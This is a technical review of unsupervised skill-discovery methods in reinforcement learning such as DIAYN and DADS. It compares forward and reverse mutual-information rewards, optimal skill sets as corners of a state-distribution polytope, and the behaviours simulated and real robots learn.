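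The comparison with DIAYN also used Ant, with an x-y prior for both methods. Over repeated runs of the same skill, the ant's paths spread out much more with DIAYN than with DADS, relative to the distance covered. As a result, a controller trained to pick skills could not steer the ant to goals with DIAYN's skills. The same kind of controller succeeded with DADS's skills, but it needed 200,000 extra samples per goal to match the planner.

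The original algorithm took 16 million steps to converge on Ant with an x-y prior. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) cut this by up to a factor of four by reusing old experience and recalculating its rewards with the latest model. Both versions reached an average reward of about 0.8. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.2, a single step typically made the correct label about twice as probable, so an observer would need several steps to identify a skill with confidence.

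The faster version could train on a real robot, D'Kitty, which is small and four-legged with 12 joints. It practised in a walled area of 4 × 4 metres for about 20 hours over three days and collected around 300,000 samples. In the first hour it learned to stay upright, which kept episodes from ending early. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but walked in fairly random directions. The reward began to rise only after that, and it rose rapidly once the robot could move predictably in particular directions. In 20 ten-second trials with random labels, the robot travelled 2.17 metres on average and fell in 5% of them. It could also plan its way to a goal. People still had to supervise resets, tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. The robot also ran out of space before the reward had levelled off.

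### The same reward in every state

DADS and DIAYN differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show whether the direction of prediction matters. To isolate it, leave out the condition on the current state and compare the rewards for being in state s under label z:

reverse: log p(z|s) − log p(z),

forward: log p(s|z) − log p(s).

Both p(s) p(z|s) and p(z) p(s|z) equal the joint probability p(s,z). Dividing each by p(s) p(z) gives

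p(z|s) / p(z) = p(s|z) / p(s).

The two rewards are therefore equal for every state and label, not just on average. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, skill 1 spends 80% of its time in A, and the average across both skills is 40%. The forward reward for skill 1 in A is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. Seeing A raises the probability of skill 1 from 0.5 to 1, so the reverse reward is log(1/0.5) = 0.69. In B both rewards are log 1 = 0, and in C both are minus infinity because skill 1 never goes there.

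Campos and colleagues illustrate the equality with a small grid and two skills that start from the central tile. Assuming perfect estimates of all the probabilities, they plot the reward for each tile, using one map per skill because both forms give the same reward. The reward is highest in visited tiles where the skills are easiest to tell apart, and zero in tiles that neither skill has visited. The zeros depend on a convention, since Bayes' rule gives 0/0 in an unvisited tile. For the reverse form, they assume that all skills are equally likely there, and for the forward form they add the same tiny number to every density. If the discriminator had an extra class for "none of these skills", the reward in unvisited tiles would be minus infinity.

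The equality weakens a common argument for the forward form. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) says that forward methods explicitly maximise H(S), the entropy of the states, and that this helps to diversify skills in practice. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also adopts a forward method, citing better exploration and strong benchmark results. But the forward form also subtracts H(S|Z), which can cancel a gain in H(S). *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In the first set, each skill occupies one state of its own. In the second, each divides its time equally between two states of its own. H(S) rises from log 4 to log 8, but H(S|Z) rises from 0 to log 2, so the mutual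 information is log 4 for both sets.

The cancellation can fail if a method estimates the two entropies in different ways. *S-EPOA* (2024) describes how CIC, a 2022 method by Laskin and colleagues, does this. CIC estimates H(S) from the distances between sampled states, and the other term with a contrastive model that learns to match transitions with the labels that produced them. The estimate of H(S) can then act as an exploration bonus by itself. If such a method explores well, this may be due to the bonus rather than the forward form.

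### Both forms use a classifier

The equality above assumes perfect models, but a related result holds for imperfect ones. Suppose there are N equally likely labels, and a density model q(s|z) estimates how often each skill visits each state. Define

q̃(z|s) = q(s|z) / Σ q(s|zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N labels. For any state, these N numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. They are the label probabilities that Bayes' rule would give if the density model were correct. The forward reward, averaged over all the skills, then becomes

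log q(s|z) − log [ (1/N) Σ q(s|zᵢ) ] = log q̃(z|s) + log N.

This is DIAYN's reward, with q̃ as the discriminator. So a forward method also predicts the skill from the state, using a generative classifier built from density models. DIAYN trains a discriminative classifier directly.

The earlier proof of the variational lower bound holds for any label probabilities that add up to 1, including q̃. The average forward reward therefore cannot exceed I(S;Z), even if the density model is poor.

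The exact p(s'|s) is an average of p(s'|s,z) weighted by p(z|s), the probability of each skill label given state s, but DADS weights the labels by p(z). Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that replacing p(s'|s) with any approximation can push the result above their objective, I(S';Z|S), so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. They defend p(z) as easy to sample from and reasonable for locomotion, where every skill should work from any state. They also tried drawing a new label at every time step, which makes p(z|s) equal to p(z), but the agent then learned no useful skills.

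What DADS computes is still a lower bound, but on a different quantity. With N equally likely labels, define

q̃(z|s,s') = q(s'|s,z) / Σ q(s'|s,zᵢ).

This is a classifier that receives both the current and the next state, and the reward in DADS is log q̃(z|s,s') + log N. Its average therefore cannot exceed the information that the whole transition carries about the label:

E[r] ≤ I(S,S';Z) = I(S;Z) + I(S';Z|S).

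The equality is the chain rule for mutual information. The DADS objective is I(S';Z|S), but the bound also includes I(S;Z), the information about the skill in the current state alone. If all skills visit every state equally often, I(S;Z) is zero and the approximation makes no difference. With continuous labels, the logarithm of an average over 500 random labels also tends to be too low, which makes the reward slightly too high and the bound only approximate.

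The choice of weights can matter a lot once the skills have separated. Suppose the state includes position, and one skill walks east while the other walks west. Far to the east, position already identifies the skill, so another step east adds nothing to I(S';Z|S). DADS still compares that step with the model's prediction for the westward skill in the same place. If the prediction is a step west, the reward is close to log 2, and the agent can keep earning it for as long as it walks. This follows from the formulas, but the published DADS experiments did not test it. Their models usually left out position, which brings p(z|s) closer to p(z).

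### Straight boundaries and free ones

Since both forms lead to a classifier, differences in the reward must come from the kind of classifier or from the information it receives. A discriminator is a neural network and can learn almost any boundary between skills. A simple density model is much more restricted. Suppose it places one normal distribution with unit variance around each skill's average state, μ_z. Substituting this into q̃ gives

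q̃(z|s) ∝ exp( μ_z·s − ½|μ_z|² ),

because the term in |s|² is the same for every label and cancels. The exponent is linear in s, so the boundaries between skills on a floor plan are straight lines.

For example, the agent might stay in the middle of a room under one skill and walk in a circle around it under another. A discriminator can separate the two skills perfectly and give each a reward of log 2. The simple density model centres both distributions on the middle of the room, so the forward reward is zero everywhere.

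This may be why *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims that reverse methods need a skill space smaller than the state space, so that the skills are distinguishable, and that forward methods need a larger one, so that no skill maps to several states. The objective itself has no such requirement. In the example from Le Tolguenec and colleagues, eight states are divided among four skills, and the objective still reaches its maximum of log 4. The claim is closer to the truth for a narrow density model, which fits a skill badly if the skill visits places far apart.

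A fixed variance also means that small differences between skills earn little reward. If two skills' average states are 0.1 units apart, a unit-variance model gives each skill only 0.0025 nats at its own average, whereas a discriminator can learn to separate them completely and give each one log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) warn in *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* that a four-legged robot could reveal its label by raising one foot to either 9 or 10 centimetres, with almost no effect on how it walks. They added noise to the discriminator's input, which hides small differences much as a fixed variance does. Without the noise, one agent appeared to make the same clockwise turn for every label. DADS is only partly protected from this problem, because its rescaling magnifies small movements if none of the skills moves much.

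Other forward methods avoid these restrictions. DADS itself uses four normal distributions per prediction, and *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* estimates each skill's density with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can represent more complicated distributions. LEADS, a method by Le Tolguenec and colleagues, replaces the density model with a classifier trained to distinguish states on the future path of one particular skill from states drawn from the mixture of all skills. An ideal classifier gives the ratio of the two probabilities, which is all the forward reward requires.

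### Rewards in places the agent has never visited

Campos and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training agents with each form in the same maze of 10 × 10 units. Each agent learned ten discrete skills with the same learning algorithm, tuned separately for each method. The forward agent used a simplified DADS that modelled states instead of transitions. The reverse agent used a discriminator on every state, as DIAYN does. Both agents stayed mostly in the first room, but their reward maps differed at the end of training.

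The discriminator divided the whole maze into separate regions, one for each skill, including areas the agent had never entered. The density model also rewarded unvisited areas, and for some skills the highest reward in the maze was in one of them. With perfect models, unvisited states would earn zero reward. Campos and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their assumption that each skill's states follow a normal distribution.

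The formula for q̃ suggests a more detailed explanation, at least if all the distributions have the same variance. For a skill on the outside of the group, the probability of its label keeps rising towards 1 as the agent moves away from the other skills, so its highest reward can be far from anywhere the agent has been. A skill surrounded by others has the most probable label only within a bounded region, and its highest reward lies inside that region. If the variances differ, the skill with the widest distribution becomes the most probable far enough out in every direction. This explanation of the measured maps is an inference from the formula.

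In both cases, the agent has no data from beyond the first room, so the reward there comes from the mathematical form of the model. That reward also did little to get the forward agent to leave the first room, because the agent learns about a reward by reaching it, and these rewards were on the far side of narrow openings.

### Flat rewards, peaked rewards and random actions

On the discriminator's map, the reward is nearly flat within each region, so a skill earns close to the maximum just by entering its own region. Campos and colleagues preferred the forward form for their method, EDL, partly because they expected a flat reward to make skills unpredictable. EDL fixes the distribution of states in advance and uses only log q(s|z) as its reward. This reward has a clear peak for each skill, but the peak comes from not subtracting the log of the average over skills.

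A small example shows this. Two skills have density models on a line, with unit variance and centres at −2 and 2. The table gives two possible rewards for the skill centred at 2, with the second measured relative to its maximum.

| Position | Full forward reward | Log-density alone |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.33 | −4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | −4.5 |

The full forward reward is as flat as a discriminator's. The skill can move between 1 and 5 and lose almost no reward, whereas the log-density alone penalises any move away from 2.

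The shape of the reward matters when training also includes a bonus for random actions. In a flat region, acting randomly doesn't lower the reward, so the bonus makes the skill's path more erratic. Campos and colleagues describe this effect for the discriminator's reward, which leads to highly random trajectories inside each region. A peaked reward counteracts the bonus, because random actions move the agent away from the peak.

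Sharma and colleagues attribute the low variance of DADS's skills to optimising for predictability as well as diversity. The measurement of lower variance is clear, but this explanation is less certain, because with perfect models mutual information penalises unpredictability only where it makes skills harder to tell apart. The entropy bonus alone is also unlikely to explain the low variance, since DADS starts with the same weight that Eysenbach and colleagues used for DIAYN.

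Continuous labels may explain part of the steadiness. When many skills have closely spaced predictions, a random deviation from one skill's prediction lands near another's. If the predictions are spread evenly over a wide area, the average in the forward reward is almost constant, so the reward falls with the square of the deviation. A discriminator for continuous labels gives a similar penalty if it places a normal distribution around its guess. Finding out how much of the steadiness comes from the direction of prediction would require comparing both forms with the same labels and inputs.

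### Different places or different movements

The skill dynamics model receives the current state, so DADS rewards skills for changing it in different ways. Two skills that stand still in different spots can earn the full reward in DIAYN, but they earn nothing in DADS if its model predicts no movement for either skill. At every step, DADS can also reward the difference between running clockwise and running anticlockwise, without needing a discriminator that reads whole trajectories, as VALOR's does. Campos and colleagues point out that when the state includes position, DADS's setup favours gaits that move in different directions.

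This is probably a large part of the practical difference between DADS and DIAYN, but it does not depend on the forward form. A discriminator could guess the label from both s and s'. By the derivation above, its reward would be a lower bound on I(S,S';Z), the same quantity as for DADS. Relative VIC's main discriminator does something similar over a whole trajectory.

### Predicting images

When states are images, predicting the skill from the state is easier than predicting the state from the skill. A discriminator only has to extract enough from the image to guess a short label, whereas a density model has to assign a probability to the entire image, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls very hard.

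Small prediction errors add up over the many values in an image. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 values. Suppose a unit-variance Gaussian model predicts the image for the correct skill with an error of 0.05 in every value, and its prediction for some other skill happens to be exact. The log-likelihood is then higher for the other skill by 12,288 × 0.05² / 2, or 15.4 nats. The maximum reward for telling 50 skills apart is only 3.9 nats, so these errors would outweigh it. Errors that are the same for every skill cancel, but the errors may differ between skills.

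Sharma and colleagues left learning from images to future work, whereas VISR learned from Atari screens with a discriminator. Xie and colleagues also used a discriminator in tasks with images, but it received compact states from a learned model of the environment. Compact states remove most of the difficulty of predicting pixels, but Xie and colleagues still rejected the forward form because it requires an average over skills. To estimate that average well, they would have had to simulate many skills from each starting state, which takes much more computation, and a small sample would have biased the result. LEADS and CIC learn to compare states with labels without predicting pixels, so in principle a forward method can avoid predicting images too.

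## Which skills would be best if the objective could be maximised exactly?

If training always worked, with a perfect discriminator and an agent that could try every policy, the skills would depend only on the objective and the environment. In a small enough environment, one can work them out by hand.

### Two skills on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the best skills for DIAYN with two skills on an N × N grid. The agent steps up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into the outer wall. They assume that each skill has settled into its long-run pattern, as in an endless episode, so the walk from the starting cell doesn't count. In their solution, each skill keeps to its own half of the grid and visits every cell there equally often.

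Without the bonus for random actions, two skills that occupy separate halves of the grid are optimal. Every cell identifies the skill, so the score reaches log 2, the maximum for two labels.

The DIAYN paper calls the even split the unique optimum in its main text, but proves only that it is an optimum. Any two skills with no cell in common also score log 2, including a pair that walk into the wall forever in opposite corners. The entropy term favours even wandering. A skill can choose all four moves with equal probability everywhere in its half except in the cells along the border, where it must avoid one of them. Choosing the moves equally gives the highest possible action entropy, log 4, and this random walk visits every cell in the half equally often. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that the even split falls short of the ceiling by log(4)/(2N), or 0.07 nats on a 10 × 10 grid, so with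 the entropy term it is close to optimal but not exactly so.

The construction has a small flaw. It requires a skill in a border cell to stand still a quarter of the time, but when that cell is in the middle of the grid, none of the four moves keeps the skill in place. If the skill instead steps sideways with probability 3/8 in each direction, it still visits its cells equally often and loses slightly less entropy.

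The entropy term also favours short borders between skills. Random actions make skills harder to tell apart only near a border, where they can take the agent into another skill's region. In a long, narrow room, the best border runs across the room's width, and in two rooms joined by a doorway, it runs through the doorway.

### Every policy as a point

DIAYN fixes the number of labels in advance. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) removes that limit by giving every possible policy its own label z. Learning then consists of choosing the probabilities p(z). Most policies end up with probability zero, and the few that remain are the skills.

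They describe a policy by how it divides its time among the states, giving later steps less weight:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s at step t).

With three states, a policy's state distribution is three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in a triangle. Not every point is achievable, but if two points are, so is every point on the line between them, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. A single policy that picks actions from the current state alone can produce the same distribution as this mixture. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable points form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides, and each of its corners corresponds to a deterministic policy.

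A policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s), which is linear in the policy's state distribution ρ. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, so for any reward that depends only on the state, some policy whose state distribution is at a corner is optimal. Conversely, each corner is optimal for some reward of this kind.

Suppose an agent can press one of four buttons. Each button sends it to state A, B or C with fixed probabilities, and it then stays in that state. Only the time after it arrives counts.

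| Button | A | B | C | Divergence from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.41 |

Buttons 1, 2 and 3 form a small triangle inside the large one, and button 4 lies just beyond the small triangle's side between buttons 1 and 2, so the achievable set is a four-sided figure with a button at each corner.

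Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each skill's distribution, ρ_z, to the average distribution of all the skills, ρ̄:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄).

If the agent uses buttons 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each, ρ̄ is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and the score is 0.46 nats. Button 4 is closer to this average than the others, so giving it any probability lowers the score. Using all four equally gives 0.43 nats.

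The same reasoning works in general. Raising p(z) slightly changes the mutual information at a rate of D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄) minus a constant. At the optimum, all skills in use therefore have the same divergence from the average, and no other policy has a larger one. The skills must also be at corners of the polytope, because any other policy is a mixture of corner policies, and replacing it with those policies, each under its own label, raises the mutual information.

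This is why the optimum for DIAYN can look so different. A skill that wanders over half a grid is not at a corner. On a 4 × 4 grid with eight labels, each skill could move back and forth between its own pair of neighbouring cells. This would score log 8, or 2.08 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for two skills that each cover half the grid.

The skills that are optimal over all policies also visit every reachable state. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, prove this for the state reached after n steps. If some policy could reach a state that the chosen skills never visit, that policy's divergence from the skills' average would be infinite, so the policy would have to be among the chosen skills. The guarantee requires a free choice of p(z) over all policies. It fails with a small, fixed number of labels, as the two skills stuck in opposite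 corners of the grid show. The guarantee also doesn't set a minimum for how often the skills visit a state.

### The smallest enclosing ball

Finding the best p(z) is the same problem as finding the smallest ball that encloses the polytope, if one measures its radius by divergence:

max I(S;Z) = min over q of max over z of D(ρ_z ‖ q).

Here q is the centre of the ball. For any q,

Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ q) = I(S;Z) + D(ρ̄ ‖ q).

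The left-hand side is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest divergence from any policy to q. The right-hand side is at least I(S;Z), so the radius of any enclosing ball must be at least the maximum mutual information. A ball of exactly that radius centred on the optimal average encloses every policy, because no policy is further from the centre than the skills in use. In the example, the centre is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the radius is 0.46, buttons 1 to 3 lie on the surface and button 4 lies inside. The divergence from one distribution to another generally differs from the divergence in the other direction, so the ball isn't round in the ordinary sense.

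Information theorists know this as a result about channel capacity, the most information a noisy channel can carry.

### Most optimal policies get no label

The equal distances also limit how many distinct skills the optimum can contain. With |S| states, the average distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill in use contributes one equation, so |S| skills are enough to fix all the unknowns. Another corner could join them only if its divergence happened to be the same. Eysenbach and colleagues assume this does not happen and conclude that the optimum uses at most |S| distinct skills.

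The optimum may use fewer skills than there are states. In the earlier example with three states, the two skills had state distributions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). A third policy with distribution (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) would also be a corner, but its divergence from the two skills' average is only 0.10, so it would get no probability.

The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there can be about a million corners but at most ten distinct skills. Extra labels do not help. In the button example, the best use of six equally likely labels is to give buttons 1, 2 and 3 two labels each.

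A missing corner matters if it is optimal for a later task. Suppose a task penalises time spent in C. Button 4 avoids C completely, while the best learned skill spends 10% of its time there. So although every learned skill is optimal for some reward, the learned set does not contain an optimal skill for every reward.

Without the assumption about coincidences, the limit fails. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that many corners may then lie on the surface of the ball. For instance, suppose six buttons have as their probabilities the six possible orderings of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. All six have a divergence of 0.30 from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so an agent in this three-state world can use six distinct skills, or only three of them, and score the same. Some of the tied sets contain two skills that are close together, and the objective doesn't favour a more widely separated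 set. To break such ties, Yang and colleagues propose an additional measure, LSEPIN, based on the least distinguishable skill.

### Finding the missing corners

Eysenbach and colleagues left open the problem of finding the smallest set of policies that covers every corner. They also showed that two simple remedies fail. The first trains a separate policy to repeat each state-action pair. The second includes actions in the mutual information, which raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but in an example with three states and four actions it still found only three of the six corners.

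*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) gives an algorithm that solves the problem. It repeatedly looks for the reward on which a new policy could improve most over the existing ones, trains the optimal policy for that reward, and adds that policy to the set. In general, the number of rewards to check grows exponentially with the number of reward features. Covering every corner takes one feature per state, but the paper's experiments used two to four features.

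Yang and colleagues instead add skills one at a time, choosing each to be as far as possible from all mixtures of the earlier ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

PWSEP(i) = min over λ of W( p(S|z_i), Σ λ_j p(S|z_j) ),

where the weights λ_j describe a mixture of the earlier skills and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If A, B and C are all one unit apart, button 4 is 0.1 from the nearest mixture of buttons 1 to 3, because every such mixture spends at least 10% of its time in C. It would therefore be the next skill the algorithm adds.

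### The best start for the worst reward

Although the skills miss many optimal policies, their average is the best starting point in one precise sense. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine that the agent starts with a state distribution ρ and then learns the reward. It moves to a new distribution ρ*, and pays for the reward it still misses plus the size of the move:

cost = (best achievable reward − reward under ρ*) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ).

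The agent picks ρ to make this as small as possible, while an adversary who knows ρ picks the reward to make it as large as possible. The theorem is that the best ρ is the average distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that the largest value the adversary can then force equals the maximum mutual information. To start from this average, the agent runs a randomly drawn skill in each episode.

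Let ρ⁺ be the best distribution for the reward. The agent can always move from ρ to ρ⁺, which incurs a penalty of D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). If the adversary chooses the reward r(s) = log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), stopping at any other ρ* incurs a larger penalty, at least D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ⁺). The worst-case penalty is therefore the largest divergence from any achievable distribution to ρ, and setting ρ to the centre of the smallest enclosing ball minimises it.

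Yang and colleagues object that few people use skills this way. Most practical methods choose one learned skill and train it further, so the relevant distance is from the optimal policy to the nearest skill. The two starting points compare as follows in the button example.

| Best policy for the task | Divergence from the average | Divergence from the nearest learned skill |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1, 2 or 3 | 0.46 | 0 |
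| Button 4 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Starting from the average is safer, with a worst case of 0.46 compared with 0.57 for starting from a single skill. But a single skill is a much better start if the task happens to suit one, and the theorem gives no guarantee for starting that way.

The cost is also idealised, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another. A real agent changes the weights of a network and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits.

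### Assumptions about rewards, policies and labels

Rewards that depend on actions fit the theory only if the state includes the previous action, which makes the polytope larger. The limit on the number of skills also assumes a finite number of states. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the limit is infinite, so it cannot explain why such a robot learns only a few distinct behaviours.

The model also assumes that every policy is available. A network of limited size, shared by all the skills, may be unable to produce some distributions, which could leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate pieces.

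The equal distances come from adjusting p(z), which DIAYN keeps uniform. With a uniform prior and no entropy bonus, corner policies are at least as good as any others, but they need not be equally far from the average. Learning the prior doesn't bring the theorem's guarantees either, because the theorem assumes that p(z) is chosen over policies that are already finished.

### What the discriminator would learn about the state

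Later theory asks what the learned features reveal about the environment. Features are identifiable if they must match the true state up to some simple transformation, whatever the network's initial weights. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for contrastive successor features (CSF), the method of Zheng and colleagues. In CSF the label z is a vector of length one, and the reward for moving from observation o to o' is [φ(o') − φ(o)]·z. The theorem is that φ(o) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix, provided that:

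- the labels are varied enough to span all the dimensions of the state;
- under label z, the change in the true state has length one and follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on z;
- over all labels together, these changes are spread evenly over all directions;
- each change in state identifies one skill;
- the observation is a continuous function of the state, and different states never look the same;
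- the model scores labels by the inner product above, and training reaches the global optimum.

The conditions on how the state changes are hard to meet. A robot's joints have limits, and it can't change all its positions and velocities by one unit in an arbitrary direction. Reizinger and colleagues defend the conditions by citing measurements of CSF's learned features, but the theorem requires the conditions to hold for the true state.

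Their experiments are therefore more informative about real robots. They gave φ as many dimensions as the simulator's state and tested how well a linear function of φ could recover that state. The fit was strong for HalfCheetah, Ant and a second four-legged robot when the network received the state directly. When the second robot learned from camera images, the features still fitted well, but the changes between consecutive features fitted only moderately. On Ant, a small fixed set of labels reduced both the fit and the state coverage. Giving φ fewer dimensions than the state also worsened the fit, but the agent still did well on later tasks, so the agent doesn't need a complete copy of the state.

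Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a policy with maximum action entropy cannot have diverse skills, because it acts the same way under every label. The proof covers only maximum entropy, so it does not rule out diverse skills with a small entropy bonus like DIAYN's.

Bastankhah and colleagues consider states with a part, such as flickering background noise, that the agent cannot influence and that does not affect the parts it can. They prove that at least one exact optimum consists of policies that ignore the noise. The discriminator's representations of the first and last states also ignore it if three further conditions hold: the representations keep only what helps to identify the skill, the policies use no more information about the state than they need, and the noise can eventually get from any value to any other.

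A representation that discards noise may also discard information that matters for control. Suppose an agent reaches a door that is locked at random half of the time. Whether the door is locked reveals nothing about which skill brought the agent there, so the representation of the last state can treat the two cases as the same, even though they give the agent very different options. For the version of the objective that uses only the state after n steps, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this representation separates all the states that matter for control under two conditions. The relevant part of the environment must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be some starting state from which the agent can reach either in exactly n steps.

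They tested the prediction about noise by adding random values to the observations in a point maze, Ant and a simulated kitchen that the agent sees through a camera. They trained with METRA, relying on Zheng and colleagues' argument that it is equivalent to a mutual information method. In all three environments, the learned representation varied roughly a thousand or more times as much with the relevant inputs as with the noise. This held without any explicit penalty for retaining irrelevant information and, in the maze, even with much larger networks.

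## What behaviours do these methods produce in practice?

Published accounts of what robots learn with these methods conflict. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues described simulated robots that learned to run, hop and do flips using an algorithm called DIAYN. In 2022, two other groups ran the same algorithm and got robots that held still in different postures. These reports can all be accurate because the experiments differed in what information the discriminator received, whether a fall ended the episode, and how long training lasted.

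### The original DIAYN skills

Eysenbach and colleagues first trained a point agent in a box, where it learned six skills that moved away from one another. A point has no limbs, so its skills can differ only in where they take it. The same is true in the hallway experiment, where the skills overlapped in a corridor before separating in the room beyond.

DIAYN also found several solutions to two classic control problems. Some skills balanced a pole on a cart at different fixed points along the track, and others balanced it while the cart slid back and forth. In the hill-climbing task, most of the successful skills reversed the car first to build up speed, but some drove it forwards, then backwards, then forwards again to the top.

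The walking robots learned the widest range of behaviours. The table also shows how the skills scored on each robot's standard task reward, which DIAYN did not use in training, alongside typical scores for algorithms that train on that reward.

| Body | Skills | Scores of the skills | Scores after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Running forwards and backwards at various speeds, running in place, backflips, flopping onto its nose | About −100 for staying in place, much higher for running forwards, much lower for running backwards | 1,000 to 5,000 |
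| Hopper | Standing, hopping forwards and backwards, diving, falling over at once | From under 100 to over 1,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Ant | Jumping, walking in arcs, turning on the spot, flipping onto its back | No higher than about 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

A score of 1,000 on Hopper or Ant doesn't require movement, because both tasks give a bonus for every step the robot survives. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1,000, and so does an untrained Ant that does nothing. None of Ant's learned skills beat that score, partly because the task rewards running in one direction and none of the skills walked in a straight line. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and a small penalty for effort. Its untrained skills score near zero but few of its learned skills do, so nearly all the learned skills involve some activity, though not necessarily travel.

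Eysenbach and colleagues also scored every skill on how far it ran, how high it jumped and how far it got from the start. Some skills did well on each measure, and they beat a single policy trained only to explore. But this tests only the best skills in the set, so a set in which most skills stood still could do well. The researchers also looked for HalfCheetah skills that matched four target behaviours. They found matches for standing upright, flipping and face-planting, but not for a handstand.

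### Postures on Ant

Park and colleagues trained DIAYN, DADS and VISR on Ant without specifying which parts of the state mattered. Each skill was labelled with a pair of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With all three methods, the ant learned to take up a different posture for each label rather than to walk in different directions. Increasing the label to five numbers did not get it walking.

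Park and colleagues measured how much the state changed over each episode by rescaling every state variable by its spread under a random policy, then computing the distance between the first and last states. On HalfCheetah and Ant, robots trained with DIAYN or DADS ended closer to their starting state than robots following a random policy. The researchers explain that a still robot's final state is more predictable, which makes the skill label easier to recover. An ant that walked in a full circle would also score close to zero, but the plots of Ant's paths show no such circles.

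In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained HalfCheetah to learn eight discrete skills, then had a controller use them to run and jump over hurdles, choosing a new skill every 25 steps. With both DIAYN and DADS, the controller cleared fewer hurdles using skills trained for 2 million episodes than using skills trained for 500,000. This is the best evidence that training itself can remove movement, because the body, labels and method stayed the same. But the experiment tested only two points in training, so it doesn't show when the decline began or whether it had finished.

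Length of training may therefore explain part of the disagreement. An episode lasted up to 200 steps, so 2 million episodes could total 400 million steps. The training curves that Eysenbach and colleagues published cover at most 1 million steps, and the original DADS took 16 million to converge on Ant. Some of the more active skills in the earlier papers might have become static with more training. But experiments in a different set of environments showed that static skills can also appear without long training.

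### Frozen poses on the DeepMind Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is another collection of simulated bodies that run in MuJoCo, with episodes that last 1,000 steps whatever the robot does. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN for 2 million steps on the suite's two-legged Walker, which moves in a vertical plane, and its four-legged Quadruped. Every DIAYN skill they examined got stuck in a frozen pose.

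They called these "yoga" poses and cited *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021) for an earlier observation of the same thing in DIAYN. But that paper uses the phrase for some of the policies found by a different algorithm, which also learned to move around, so it is weak support for a claim about DIAYN.

Laskin and colleagues considered the poses of little use for later tasks, but their results are more mixed. They fine-tuned each pretrained agent, and an agent with no pretraining, for 100,000 steps on each of 12 tasks. The expert also had no pretraining, but trained on the task for 2 million steps. Each score is an average over ten runs, and the last row also averages over four tasks.

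| Task | No pretraining | DIAYN pretraining | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: stand | 899 | 695 | 984 |
| Walker: walk | 748 | 498 | 971 |
| Walker: run | 325 | 158 | 796 |
| Walker: flip | 538 | 319 | 799 |
| Quadruped: stand | 392 | 851 | 920 |
| Quadruped: walk | 229 | 576 | 866 |
| Quadruped: run | 157 | 433 | 888 |
| Quadruped: jump | 236 | 660 | 888 |
| Robot arm: reach | 100 | 31 | 203 |

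DIAYN slowed learning on Walker and the arm, but it more than doubled every score on Quadruped. Fine-tuning changes the skill, so a pose only has to be a good starting point. A controller that has to use frozen skills, as in the hurdle task, benefits much less from them.

### Episodes that end when the robot falls

Early termination is a common explanation for the difference between the 2018 results and the later ones. In OpenAI Gym, a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over. DIAYN's reward is usually positive, so a robot that falls usually loses the reward it would have collected in the remaining steps. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the episode continues after a fall, so the robot can keep collecting reward by lying on the floor in a distinctive position. *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) argues that early termination limits Gym's Hopper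 to the few behaviours that are possible while balanced.

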